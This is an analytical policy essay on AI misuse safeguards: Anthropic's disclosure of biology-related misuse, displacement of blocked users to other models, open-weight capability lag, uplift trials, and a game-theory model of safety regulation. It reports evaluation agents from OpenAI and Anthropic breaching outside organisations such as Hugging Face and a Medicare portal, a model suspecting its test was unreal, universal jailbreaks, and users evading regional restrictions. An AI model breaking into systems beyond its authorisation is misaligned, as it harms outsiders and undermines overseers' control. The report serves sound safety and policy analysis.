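On 10 September, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. It banned the accounts. Anthropic explicitly says that it shared its findings with governments in only one case, although press reports gave the impression that it had reported all five.

That case began in May, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed research by a military institute that would have made a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform used a zero-retention service to hide what the scientists were asking. Anthropic banned the accounts it found and told government authorities and the affected AI companies, but the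 operator was back within days.

The other cases involved bird flu, toxins, and the family of viruses that includes smallpox. In the bird flu case, the safeguards on Anthropic's stronger models pushed the researcher towards weaker ones, which Anthropic thinks gave mostly clerical help. The classifiers did not block the smallpox-family or toxin research, which had plausible medical uses. Anthropic says it banned the users in both toxin cases because they had evaded its regional restrictions.

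Anthropic writes that the people involved are working scientists and that it does not claim they meant harm. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* also stresses this point. Anthropic withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries because identifying them could put them in danger. This protects innocent researchers, but nobody outside Anthropic and the organisations it informed can check its judgement.

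OpenAI's threshold for violence would not have helped here. A research programme can take years, so the danger is not imminent, and no particular person is under threat. Calling the local police would also achieve little if the state funds the research. Other governments can act on the information, for instance through diplomacy or export controls, and other AI companies can check whether the same customers are using their models.

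False alarms are also harder to resolve. The police can visit a man who has written about killing his neighbour and judge whether he is dangerous, but even an expert may be unable to tell vaccine research from weapons research from a grant application. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Reporting them all would mostly have put honest scientists under suspicion. But a government may have other evidence about an institute that makes a case more or less alarming, so Anthropic has good reason to share the few most serious cases before it is certain.

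### When a test harms an outsider

From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later reported that about 700 agents took part. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. OpenAI didn't establish until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and it disclosed this the next day. Until then, Hugging Face had to investigate without knowing that the attack came from a test.

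Hugging Face later received trusted access to OpenAI's security models. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in August. It also began looking for similar cases and publishing them. In September it disclosed six more incidents of unexpected, concerning or unauthorised behaviour and promised regular reports, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI "misalignment" incidents after Hugging Face breach*. That description is broad, so the number doesn't show how many outsiders the incidents affected.

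Global News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* reported that later that month OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted with several American government websites in unexpected ways. Hours later, the company had paused training of its latest models, according to the Associated Press.

Anthropic's tests have also harmed outsiders. On 30 July the company disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Anadolu Agency reported that the incidents went back to April.

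The Australian government went uninformed for much longer than Hugging Face. An AI model accessed a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June, and the government learned of it 84 days later, on 10 September. Until a victim learns of an intrusion, it doesn't know to change its passwords, check its records or warn the people whose data it holds.

The objections to reporting a dangerous user hardly apply when a developer reports an intrusion by its own model. The report doesn't reveal a customer's private conversations, and it doesn't depend on a prediction of what somebody might do, because the intrusion has already happened. The developer may need a few days to establish the facts, which is a good reason to delay a full report, but it can send a short warning in the meantime. It may also fear lawsuits and bad publicity, but those aren't good reasons to delay.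 The developer also has the records of what its model did, while a victim with weaker security than Hugging Face might never notice the intrusion.

### Whether the tests are still worth running

The organisations that models broke into had not agreed to take part in a test. Any account of what evaluations achieve should subtract the harm to these organisations from the benefit to everyone else.

Suppose a test has a one-in-ten chance of finding a fault that would cause $50 million of damage after release. If the developer then fixes the fault, the test prevents $5 million of damage on average. The test also has a one-in-twenty chance of getting out of control and causing $20 million of damage to outsiders, or $1 million on average. With these invented figures, the test is worth running if it costs less than $4 million.

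Better isolation might cost $200,000 and cut the chance of an escape to one in 200. The average damage to outsiders would fall by $900,000, to $100,000. The developer would pay the $200,000 but save only what it would otherwise have lost through compensation, investigations and damage to its reputation. If those savings came to less than $200,000, leaving the test poorly isolated would be cheaper for the developer.

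The intrusions are therefore a stronger reason to isolate tests than to run fewer of them. The UK AI Security Institute caught GPT-6 Astra attacking other systems in a simulation, so no real organisation was harmed. However, Astra often suspected that its surroundings weren't real. Some tests may need a real connection, but the developer could limit which addresses the model can reach and have somebody ready to stop it.

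Without the tests, outsiders would still be exposed to the same models after release. An agent that breaks into a stranger's system during an evaluation might do the same while working for a customer, and a small deployer would be less likely than OpenAI to notice.

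## Measuring whether misuse is prevented or moved elsewhere

Developers mostly report the effects of their safeguards as counts, such as accounts banned or requests blocked. These counts don't measure the benefit to the public. The number of blocks can rise because a classifier has become less accurate and stops more people who meant no harm. It can also fall when a safeguard is working well, because attackers know about it and stay away.

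The counts also leave out what blocked people do next. They may give up, reword the request, open a new account or try another company's model. The benefit of a safeguard is how much less harm happens with it than without it, but nobody can directly observe how much harm would have happened without it.

### A formula for prevented misuse

Displacement is misuse that moves to another tool after a safeguard blocks it on the first. A simple formula allows for it:

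misuse prevented = A × b × (1 − s × q)

A is the number of attempts at misuse, b is the share of attempts that the safeguard blocks, and s is the share of blocked people who switch to another tool. The variable q is their success with the substitute relative to the success they would have had with the first tool. It is 1 if the substitute works just as well for them and 0 if it is useless to them.

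In an invented case with 1,000 attempts, b = 0.9, s = 0.6 and q = 0.7, the safeguard blocks 900 attempts. The people behind 540 of them switch to a substitute, where they have 70 per cent of the success they would have had without the safeguard. That is equivalent to 378 unblocked attempts, so the safeguard has prevented the equivalent of 522. A developer that claimed all 900 would overstate the safeguard's effect by 72 per cent.

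| Change to the example | Attempts prevented |
|---|---|
| None | 522 |
| The safeguard blocks less (b = 0.8) | 464 |
| The safeguard blocks more (b = 0.95) | 551 |
| Few people switch, and the substitute is poor (s = 0.3, q = 0.3) | 819 |
| Nearly everyone switches, and the substitute is as good (s = 0.9, q = 1) | 90 |

Developers publish far more about b than about s or q, but over plausible ranges s and q change the answer much more.

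The formula gives every attempt equal weight, so it has to be calculated separately for each kind of harm. Otherwise a thousand blocked phishing emails would outweigh one blocked request about a pathogen. It also takes A as given, although some people never try because they expect a block. A developer would have to count those people as part of the benefit and subtract the harm from false refusals. Depending on the pass-through, b may be lower in a deployer's product than in the developer's own app.

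Finally, preventing 522 attempts prevents fewer than 522 attacks, because many people would fail even if the model gave them everything they asked for, and some would have succeeded with a search engine. The benefit of preventing an attempt depends on how much the model adds to what the person could do anyway, which researchers call uplift.

### How much the safeguards block

Independent testers in 2026 broadly found that leading closed models refuse most plainly dangerous requests, but that a tester who keeps adapting the wording can often get round the refusals. In SecureBio's test, GPT-6 Astra refused about 83 per cent of the biology requests it should have refused. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that work on many different requests, in xAI's Grok 4.5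 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

When a new jailbreak for a closed model starts to circulate, b falls, and it recovers once the developer learns of the jailbreak and repairs the model. A yearly average would hide the weeks when attackers got through.

The value of b also depends on whether it is measured per attempt or per person. If a safeguard has a 90 per cent chance of stopping each attempt, independently of the others, someone who tries ten times has only a 35 per cent chance of being stopped every time. With 1,000 such people and the same s and q as before, the safeguard would stop about 200 of them instead of 522. In practice the attempts are not independent, since a classifier that stops one version of a request will probably stop a similar one, and a developer may ban the person before the tenth attempt. In this example, the value of b for persistent people therefore probably lies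 between 35 and 90 per cent.

A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert review, judged that all current techniques for managing AI risks are flawed, but that layering them can give much stronger protection. Three layers that each miss 30 per cent of attempts would together miss less than 3 per cent if they failed independently. But a jailbreak that disguises a request as fiction may get past both the model and the classifier for the same reason, in which case the second layer adds little protection.

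### How many people switch

Threat reports contain good examples of people who carried on after being blocked. In the biology cases that Anthropic disclosed in September, the bird flu researcher switched to weaker Claude models. That switch had a low q, since Anthropic thinks those models gave mostly clerical help. The operator of the life-science platform returned soon after the ban, and Anthropic's warning to other AI companies suggests that the platform's customers could already choose between models from more than one developer.

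Defenders also switch models, as Hugging Face did when it moved to Z.ai's GLM-5.2 for its investigation. An attacker with the same skills and hardware could presumably have switched too.

None of these cases gives a value for s. After a ban, a person who loses interest looks the same in the developer's records as one who downloads an open-weight model, because both accounts become inactive. The developer mostly catches people who come back to its own service. Threat reports also mostly cover persistent and well-organised people, since those cases are the most interesting. A state laboratory will nearly always look for another tool, but a bored teenager often won't, so the share of switchers in these reports is probably higher than among everyone the developer has blocked.

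In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) offers indirect evidence that restrictions push people elsewhere. In a 2025 survey by the research company Gartner, 69 per cent of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees in their organisations were using prohibited AI tools. Gomes also cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of export-controlled Nvidia chips in about eight months before American prosecutors dismantled it.

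Both examples show that demand continues after a ban, but neither comes close to measuring s. An organisation of 10,000 people counts towards Gartner's 69 per cent if its security chief suspects a handful of them, and most of those employees only want help with their work. Chip smugglers were motivated by large profits, but downloading a model is much easier than smuggling processors, so people who want one may be more likely to switch than the smuggling case suggests.

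### How good the substitute is

The obvious substitute is an open-weight model, because its developer can't ban anyone who runs a private copy. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. It measured the lag on an index that combines results from many benchmarks, where the average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

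In July, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that, in hacking specifically, leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones for experts. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well on them as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier.

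The higher figure comes from simulated computer networks. One of them has about 20 machines, and a full attack on it takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with the older Opus 4.5. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a separate index of hacking ability in October and found that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, also includes an earlier estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in general.

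| Date | What was measured | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, most of the year | Hacking (AISI) | 6 to 10 months |
| October 2025 | General ability (Epoch AI) | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | General ability (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| July 2026 | Hacking (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Hacking (Barry) | 6 to 7 months |

The two hacking estimates from 2026 come from different tests, so they don't show that the gap widened between July and October. In both, the gap is a matter of months.

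A lag in months doesn't translate directly into q, because q depends on what the person is trying to do. If an attack needs only what Opus 4.5 could do in November 2025, someone blocked by Fable loses almost nothing by switching to GLM-5.2. If the attack needs something only the newest closed models can do, GLM-5.2 may be useless.

Tests of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, illustrate the second situation. UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that the model was significantly worse at hacking than the newest closed models. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Kimi K3 did not reach the most severe outcome, running code of its choice on the target, in any of 41 tasks. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, reached it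 in 20 tasks on average.

If a model fails all 41 tasks, the estimate of q is zero. But a model with a true success rate of 7 per cent would also fail them all about one time in twenty, so q could be as high as 0.14. In the invented case, that would raise the number of prevented attempts from 522 to 824.

Developers' own published results tend to suggest a higher q. Z.ai described GLM-5.2 as roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on a software engineering test that CAISI had written itself, so no model could have seen the answers in training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, and beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on a test of exploiting flaws.

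Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two outside companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 about equal to leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws. Graphistry suggested that Z.ai may have illegally distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai didn't respond, and the claim is unproven. If it is true, closed models were used to build their own substitute, and how long open models take to catch up depends partly on how well closed-model developers can detect distillation.

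Refusals by the substitute would also lower q, but GLM-5.2 seems to refuse rarely. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, gave it offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks that could be used for good or harm. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of them, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. SaferAI also judged GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in both fields.

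The "none" result applies only to SaferAI's own tasks. NIST, the American standards agency to which CAISI belongs, found that GLM-5.2 refuses some sensitive biology questions, though fewer than the American models it used for comparison. But anyone who runs the weights privately can remove the refusals, so in the long run q depends on the substitute's abilities rather than its refusals.

Price isn't much of an obstacle either. AISI estimated that a long run on its simulated networks cost $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. But those are prices for hosted services, and anyone who doesn't want a company to see their requests has to buy or rent very large machines. That requirement lowers q much more for a lone criminal than for a government.

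### Studies that could measure the whole effect

Multiplying separate guesses for b, s and q compounds their errors, so it would be better to measure the final effect directly. A developer could do this by switching on a new classifier for a randomly chosen fifth of its accounts each week and comparing them with the accounts that don't have it yet. Because the order is random, a later difference in misuse between the groups probably comes from the classifier.

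The developer would need to count misuse the same way in both groups, perhaps by asking reviewers to read a random sample of conversations. If it counted with the new classifier, it would detect more misuse in the accounts where the classifier was running.

Displacement can badly distort such a study. Suppose two groups each contain 100 people who misuse the model. The classifier blocks 90 people in the first group, and 30 of them open accounts in the second. This leaves 10 misusers in the first group and 130 in the second. The total has fallen from 200 to 140, so the classifier has stopped 60 people, but comparing the groups would suggest that it cut misuse by 92 per cent. If the 30 had gone to another company's model instead, the comparison would suggest a 90 per cent cut and leave out their continued misuse.

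Comparing whole countries reduces switching between the groups being compared, because moving between countries is harder than opening an account. A developer could introduce a fraud classifier in Spain some months before Portugal, and researchers could compare the fraud that banks and police record in each country, which would include fraud committed with other tools. But a fraudster in Spain may have victims in Brazil, and he can make his traffic appear to come from Portugal. Fraud in the two countries might also diverge for reasons unrelated to the classifier.

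Researchers could also compare products, such as a model with strict classifiers and an older one without them. But people choose which product to use. If attackers avoid the strict model, it will receive few attempts at misuse, and researchers who make a naive comparison would conclude that the classifiers prevented misuse that had actually moved to the older model.

The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June is hard to use as a measure of how readily people switch models. A government order removed a leading model for everyone at once, so a sudden rise in the use of other models could have shown this. But Z.ai began offering GLM-5.2 to its subscribers on 13 June, the day after the order. Lambert (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, suspects that Z.ai wanted to exploit resentment of Anthropic's restrictions on AI researchers. A rise in GLM-5.2's use could therefore reflect the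 order, the launch or the publicity. It would also mostly reflect programmers who had lost a useful tool, and they may switch more or less readily than people who plan attacks.

A randomised uplift trial avoids several of these difficulties. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without a model, then compare how many in each group complete a task that resembles a step in an attack.

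| Design | Main source of bias | Likely effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Staggered introduction across accounts | Blocked people move to accounts still waiting, or to other companies | Overstates prevention |
| Comparison of countries | Harm and users cross borders, and the countries differ in other ways | Either direction; crossing alone usually understates prevention |
| Comparison of products | Attackers choose the product with weaker safeguards | Overstates prevention |
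| Before and after a withdrawal | Other events happen at the same time | Either direction |
| Uplift trial | Volunteers differ from attackers in skill and motive | Either direction |

The comparisons of accounts and countries work only for misuse that is common enough to count, such as spam and fraud. No developer could responsibly leave half its users without safeguards against pathogen misuse to run a study, and biological attacks are so rare that the study would almost certainly find none in either group. For the most serious harms, trials on harmless stand-in tasks are probably the best available method.

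### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use only the internet. Everyone worked without human guidance on tasks that together model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they produced was harmless.

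The main measure was the share of people who completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). This difference could easily be due to chance. But so few people finished that the result doesn't show that models make no difference. The success rate with models could have been anywhere from a quarter of the rate without them to 2.6 times as high. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that about 19 per cent would finish without models and 40 per cent with them.

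Other results weakly suggest a modest benefit. Among people with models, 68.8 per cent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with models also got further in 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that models raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, though the range of 0.74 to 2.62 is also consistent with no benefit. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

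The trial helps show how much there was for safeguards to prevent, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they work, because the models ran without their safety classifiers. If a model adds nothing to what a novice can do with the internet, blocking him from using the model prevents nothing, however good the classifier. If the model raises his success rate from 5 to 7 per cent, blocking 1,000 such novices who had no substitute would prevent 20 successes.

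That result weakens the case for biology classifiers based on the danger from novices using mid-2025 models. It is less useful for judging today's risk, because newer models have far more knowledge of virology and people may have become better at using them. The scientists Anthropic banned this year were not novices, either. But the trial left out an obstacle to a real attack, since the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials that an attacker would have to obtain.

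A trial could test safeguards directly by adding a third group. The first group would have only the internet, the second would have an unprotected model, and the third would have a protected model and permission to switch to any open-weight model. Suppose their success rates were 10, 30 and 22 per cent. The unprotected model would have raised the success rate by 20 percentage points, and the safeguards would have removed 8 of those points, or 40 per cent of the increase. This reduction would already include the effects of blocking, switching and the quality of the substitute model.

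Such a trial would need about 470 people in each group, or roughly 1,400 in all, to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 30 and 22 per cent. Hacking trials would be easier to run on that scale because they need no laboratory. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes one that the UK AI Security Institute commissioned, in which half of the 157 participants had AI tools and the rest did not.

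Even a large trial would measure switching somewhat inaccurately. Volunteers who are allowed to change models don't risk arrest, and they may give up sooner than a person who badly wants to attack somebody. Researchers could pay volunteers for success to make them more persistent, but they could hardly reproduce a terrorist's motives or a state's budget.

### Records that only companies have

A developer can find out how many people it blocked for each kind of misuse, how often they tried again, and how many later came back under another name. It could publish these figures as percentages without identifying anybody or helping attackers. The figures would be incomplete for customers with zero data retention.

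Cloud hosts that sell several developers' models may see a customer move from one model to another after a refusal. Z.ai can observe people who use GLM-5.2 through its own service, but nobody has comprehensive records of what people do with private copies.

Developers could combine some of their records without exchanging names. Each would use the same method to scramble the payment details of accounts it had banned for serious misuse, and a trusted organisation would look for matches. If 20 per cent of the people one company banned appeared in another's records within a month, s would be at least 0.2 for that group. The true value would be higher, because matching would miss people who changed their details or moved to open-weight models.

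Police can also provide evidence, since they can often see from an attacker's seized computer which models he used and which refused him. This evidence would cover only people who went on to commit a crime and were caught, so it would include hardly anyone whom a safeguard had discouraged. It would still help show which substitutes attackers choose. There is currently little evidence about which models attackers download, and the debate relies heavily on what is available to them.

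### What a few months' delay is worth

If an open-weight model will match today's best closed model within months, restricting the closed model can only delay attackers from getting its abilities. AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, in which defenders with the strongest closed models can act before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards.

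Suppose people make 1,000 attempts a month at something only a closed model can do, and that b = 0.9 and s = 0.6 in the formula. No substitute exists for six months, so q is 0 and the safeguard prevents 900 attempts a month. Then an open-weight model raises q to 0.9, and the safeguard prevents 414 a month. The lack of a good substitute therefore accounts for 2,916 of the attempts prevented in the first six months. Defenders may gain more than that, because if they use the six months to fix half of the flaws, half of the attempts made after the delay will fail too.

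Open-weight developers also see some value in delaying release. Axios reported that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to strengthen its controls, and gave selected security partners access first. Z.ai had less commercial reason to restrict its model than Anthropic or OpenAI, since it was about to give the weights away. But two weeks is a short time for a hospital, which may take months to update its machines.

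A remark by XBOW, which sells automated penetration testing, supports the case for closed access. Aspen Digital quotes the company as saying that GLM-5.2 is not the next Mythos, but would have been if it had appeared six months earlier. During those six months, the leading closed models improved and security teams used them. As long as closed models keep improving, some new ability is always available only through them, even as the protection expires for older ones.

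The delay helps little unless defenders get their repairs to users. On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update. The code for a fix becomes public first, and a model can use it to work out which flaw the fix repairs. GLM-5.3 built attacks this way for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, and the attacks needed only one click from the victim. This is a reason to shorten the gap between publishing a fix and delivering it, more than a reason to stop looking for flaws, because attackers with a strong enough model could find the same flaws themselves.

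Restricting the best closed models still withheld something from attackers in July, when Kimi K3 failed all 41 of the hardest exploitation attempts. Critics think this advantage is shrinking or already gone. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that open-weight models had closed the gap. He was commenting on a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. His claim was too strong for the hardest exploits, but it is much more persuasive for ordinary hacking tasks.

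AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) accepts that closed access measurably lowers risk, but argues that a general technology should be restricted only on confident evidence of harm. It also points to other defences, such as customer checks by companies that sell synthetic DNA. The article, published in August 2025, said that the best models gave attackers only negligible advantages. That claim has been harder to maintain for hacking since April 2026, when AISI saw some of its largest jumps in ability, from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

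Gomes objects that restriction without a supervised alternative can make matters worse, because people move to services that nobody can audit. A developer that blocks a would-be attacker may lose track of him. If it had let him continue and monitored him, it might have identified him or warned his target.

This objection can be tested against the invented case. Suppose that a developer blocks nobody but monitors everyone, and that monitoring stops a share m of the 1,000 attempts. Then 1,000 × (1 − m) succeed. If the developer also blocks, 100 attempts get past the block, of which monitoring stops the same share, and another 378 succeed on an unmonitored substitute. The two policies do equally well when

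1,000 × (1 − m) = 100 × (1 − m) + 378

which gives m = 0.58. In general, the break-even point is 1 − s × q. Blocking does worse only if monitoring alone would stop more than 58 per cent of the attempts, which seems unlikely when an attacker can finish within an hour. The calculation is also slightly unfair to blocking, because a blocked request still leaves a record. Anthropic's investigation of the life-science platform began with one.

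The critics' position gets stronger as the substitute improves. For a software flaw that any recent open-weight model can find, q is close to 1. If nine in ten blocked people switch, monitoring would do better than blocking if it stopped just over 10 per cent of attempts. For an exploit that only the newest closed models can write, q is close to 0, and monitoring would have to stop nearly all attempts to do better.

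## How a safety rule for one firm changes what the other does

A law that makes deployers responsible for safety could lead model developers to do less about it. If the clinic's note-taking software must meet a safety standard before anyone may sell it, the developer knows that the software firm must make up for whatever the model lacks. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) use game theory to work out what each firm will do if it expects the other to pursue its own profit. They find that a weak rule for deployers alone can make the finished product less safe than no rule would. The paper has since appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

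### How the two firms share the work

In the simplest version of the model, safety is a single number. The developer brings the technology to a safety level β0, and the deployer then raises it to β1 or leaves it there. The finished product earns r for each unit of safety, and the developer gets a share δ of that revenue.

Each firm pays for the safety it adds. The cost rises with the square of the amount, so a second unit costs three times as much as the first. The constants c0 and c1 set how expensive safety is for the developer and the deployer. Their profits are:

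developer's profit = δrβ1 − c0β0²

deployer's profit = (1 − δ)rβ1 − c1(β1 − β0)²

Each firm's revenue depends on the final level β1, whoever supplied it, so each would like the other to do more of the work.

Suppose r is 4, the firms split the revenue equally, and both cost constants are 1. These numbers are invented, and the split stays the same whatever the safety rules are. Each firm then receives 2 for every unit of safety in the finished product.

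The calculation starts with the deployer because it moves last. Whatever the developer supplied, the deployer adds safety until the next small improvement would cost more than it brings in, which happens once it has added 1. The developer knows this, faces the same costs and also supplies 1. The product's total safety is therefore 2, and each firm receives 4, spends 1 and keeps 3.

### A minimum for the deployer alone

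Now suppose a regulator bans the sale of products with a safety level below 1.8. The product's safety falls from 2 to 1.8, because the developer stops contributing to it. If the developer supplies nothing, the deployer must add all 1.8 itself or give up the product. Adding it costs the deployer 3.24 and brings in 3.6, so the deployer keeps the product and earns 0.36. The developer then earns 3.6 without spending anything, compared with 3 before the rule.

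Without the rule, the developer would have lost money by doing this. The deployer would have added only 1, and the developer would have earned 2.

| Minimum safety level | Developer supplies | Final level | Developer earns | Deployer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.4 for the deployer's product | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.8 for the deployer's product | 0 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| 2.4 for the deployer's product | 0.21 | 2.4 | 4.76 | 0 |
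| 1.2 for the developer's model | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.96 | 3.4 |
| 1.2 for the model and 2.4 for the product | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

A minimum below 1.5 changes nothing, because the developer would earn less than 3 by withdrawing. The product's safety falls most, by almost a quarter, when the minimum is just above 1.5. A minimum of 2 or more can't make the product less safe, but it can wipe out the deployer's profit. At 2.4, the developer supplies just enough to keep the deployer from quitting and takes all the profit.

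### Minimums for both firms

With minimum safety levels of 1.2 for the developer's model and 2.4 for the finished product, each firm adds 1.2. Each receives 4.8 and spends 1.44, which leaves 3.36. The product is safer and both firms earn more than without a rule.

The firms could have promised each other to add 1.2 without any law, but the deployer would have had a reason to break its promise. Once the developer had supplied 1.2, the deployer could earn 3.4 by adding only 1, instead of 3.36 by keeping its promise. The developer would then earn 2.96, less than before the deal. It would foresee this and supply only 1. Laufer and colleagues describe regulation that prevents such broken promises as a commitment device, and suggest that this role may help explain why some companies ask for regulation. Companies may also want rules that burden their rivals, so their support is weak evidence for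 this explanation. A contract requiring a set level of safety might also work, if the developer could check that the deployer had reached it.

Setting a minimum for both firms doesn't always help. If the developer had to supply only 0.5 and the product had to reach 1.8, the developer would supply 0.5 and earn 3.35, and the product would still end at 1.8. The developer's minimum would have to be at least about 0.77 to prevent the fall.

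Higher minimums for both firms can raise profits further. Profits peak at 4 each when the minimums are 2 and 4, and fall back to 3 each when they are 3 and 6. Above 4 and 8, both firms would lose money, so nobody would sell the product. The rule that earns the firms the most could still be too weak for the public, because neither profit formula includes harm to outsiders.

### When the effect occurs

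Laufer and colleagues prove that at least one weak rule for the deployer will backfire whenever both firms get a share of the revenue and costs rise with the square of the effort. They expect the same when costs rise with higher powers of the effort. Not every weak rule backfires, as the minimum of 1.4 shows. The range of harmful rules is wider when the developer gets more of the revenue. In the invented example, only minimums between 1.8 and 2 would backfire if the developer got 20 per cent, but those between about 1.22 and 2 would if it got 80 per cent.

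In a second version of the model, the firms choose both safety and performance. A theorem in a revision of the paper from June 2025 holds that some weak rule for the deployer will backfire if both firms meet this condition:

cαβ < the smallest of √(cααcββ), cααrβ/rα and cββrα/rβ

Here α is performance and β is safety. The costs of improving them separately are cαα and cββ, while cαβ is how much improving one raises the cost of improving the other. The product earns rα for each unit of performance and rβ for each unit of safety. When the condition holds, both firms would invest in safety and performance without any rule. Rules can also backfire when the condition fails, for instance if the firms would otherwise invest only in safety, as in the simpler version. But if they would otherwise invest only in performance, safety would start at zero and no rule could lower it.

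Laufer and colleagues also show that minimums slightly above the unregulated levels can raise both firms' profits. This theorem has the stricter condition that cαβ can't be too far below zero either. When work on performance already makes safety much cheaper, the firms may gain little from a rule that requires more of it.

The revision's backfiring theorem seems to contain a slip. It sets the deployer's minimum just below β0, the developer's own contribution. In the paper's basic example, β0 is 0.25 and the deployer adds another 0.25 anyway, so such a minimum would change nothing. In the simulations, as in the simpler model, backfiring occurs when the minimum is just below the final level of 0.5. The simulations therefore support the two-attribute result better than the theorem as printed.

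In simulations in the first version of the paper, the developer put all its effort into performance when only the deployer faced a safety rule. Buyers might then see the model improve while the deployer did more of the safety work.

### Renegotiating the revenue

Firms could respond to a new rule by changing how they split the revenue. Laufer and colleagues simulated 49,686 games with three kinds of bargain, in which the firms maximised their combined profit, the product of their profits, or the smaller profit. Some rules backfired under all three.

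Bargaining can still reduce the problem. Under the same rule of 1.8, if the firms chose the split that gives the highest figure when their profits are multiplied together (the Nash bargaining solution), they would cut the developer's share from 50 per cent to just under 20 per cent. The developer would then gain nothing by withdrawing, because it would receive so little of the revenue, and the product would stay at 2.

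If the minimum were 1.96, they would have to cut the developer's share below 4 per cent to keep it from withdrawing. They would do better to accept the lower level, so the rule would backfire, but safety would fall by only 2 per cent. This kind of bargaining narrows the range of harmful minimums from 1.5–2 to about 1.87–2. A small software firm that buys access at a published price can't bargain, so the fixed split may describe its situation better.

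### Work that a deployer can't replace

The simple model treats a unit of safety from the deployer as a perfect substitute for one from the developer. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer gives the two firms different jobs, using the example of clinical-notes software. The developer trains the model and runs general tests on it, while the software company checks how it performs in clinics and arranges human review. He adds that the software company can't easily find weaknesses its product inherits from the model.

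Making the deployer's work more expensive doesn't remove the effect. If the deployer's costs in the invented example were a hundred times higher, the unregulated product would reach a safety level of 1.01, and minimums between about 0.66 and 1.01 would still backfire. The developer would do most of the safety work but leave the deployer as much as the deployer could afford.

The effect disappears when the deployer can't do the work at any price. A software firm can't retrain a closed model to refuse requests for weapons knowledge. If a law banned the firm from selling products built on models without that training, the rule would also put pressure on the developer, which would have to provide the training or lose the revenue.

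In their model, Laufer and colleagues also assume that the deployer can only add safety, although they acknowledge that fine-tuning can reduce it. A safety minimum for the finished product would at least catch that reduction, unlike one for the developer's AI model.

### Other customers and rival developers

A developer usually sells the same model to many industries. If a safety rule applies only to clinics, the developer has to weigh what it saves on clinics against what it loses in other industries.

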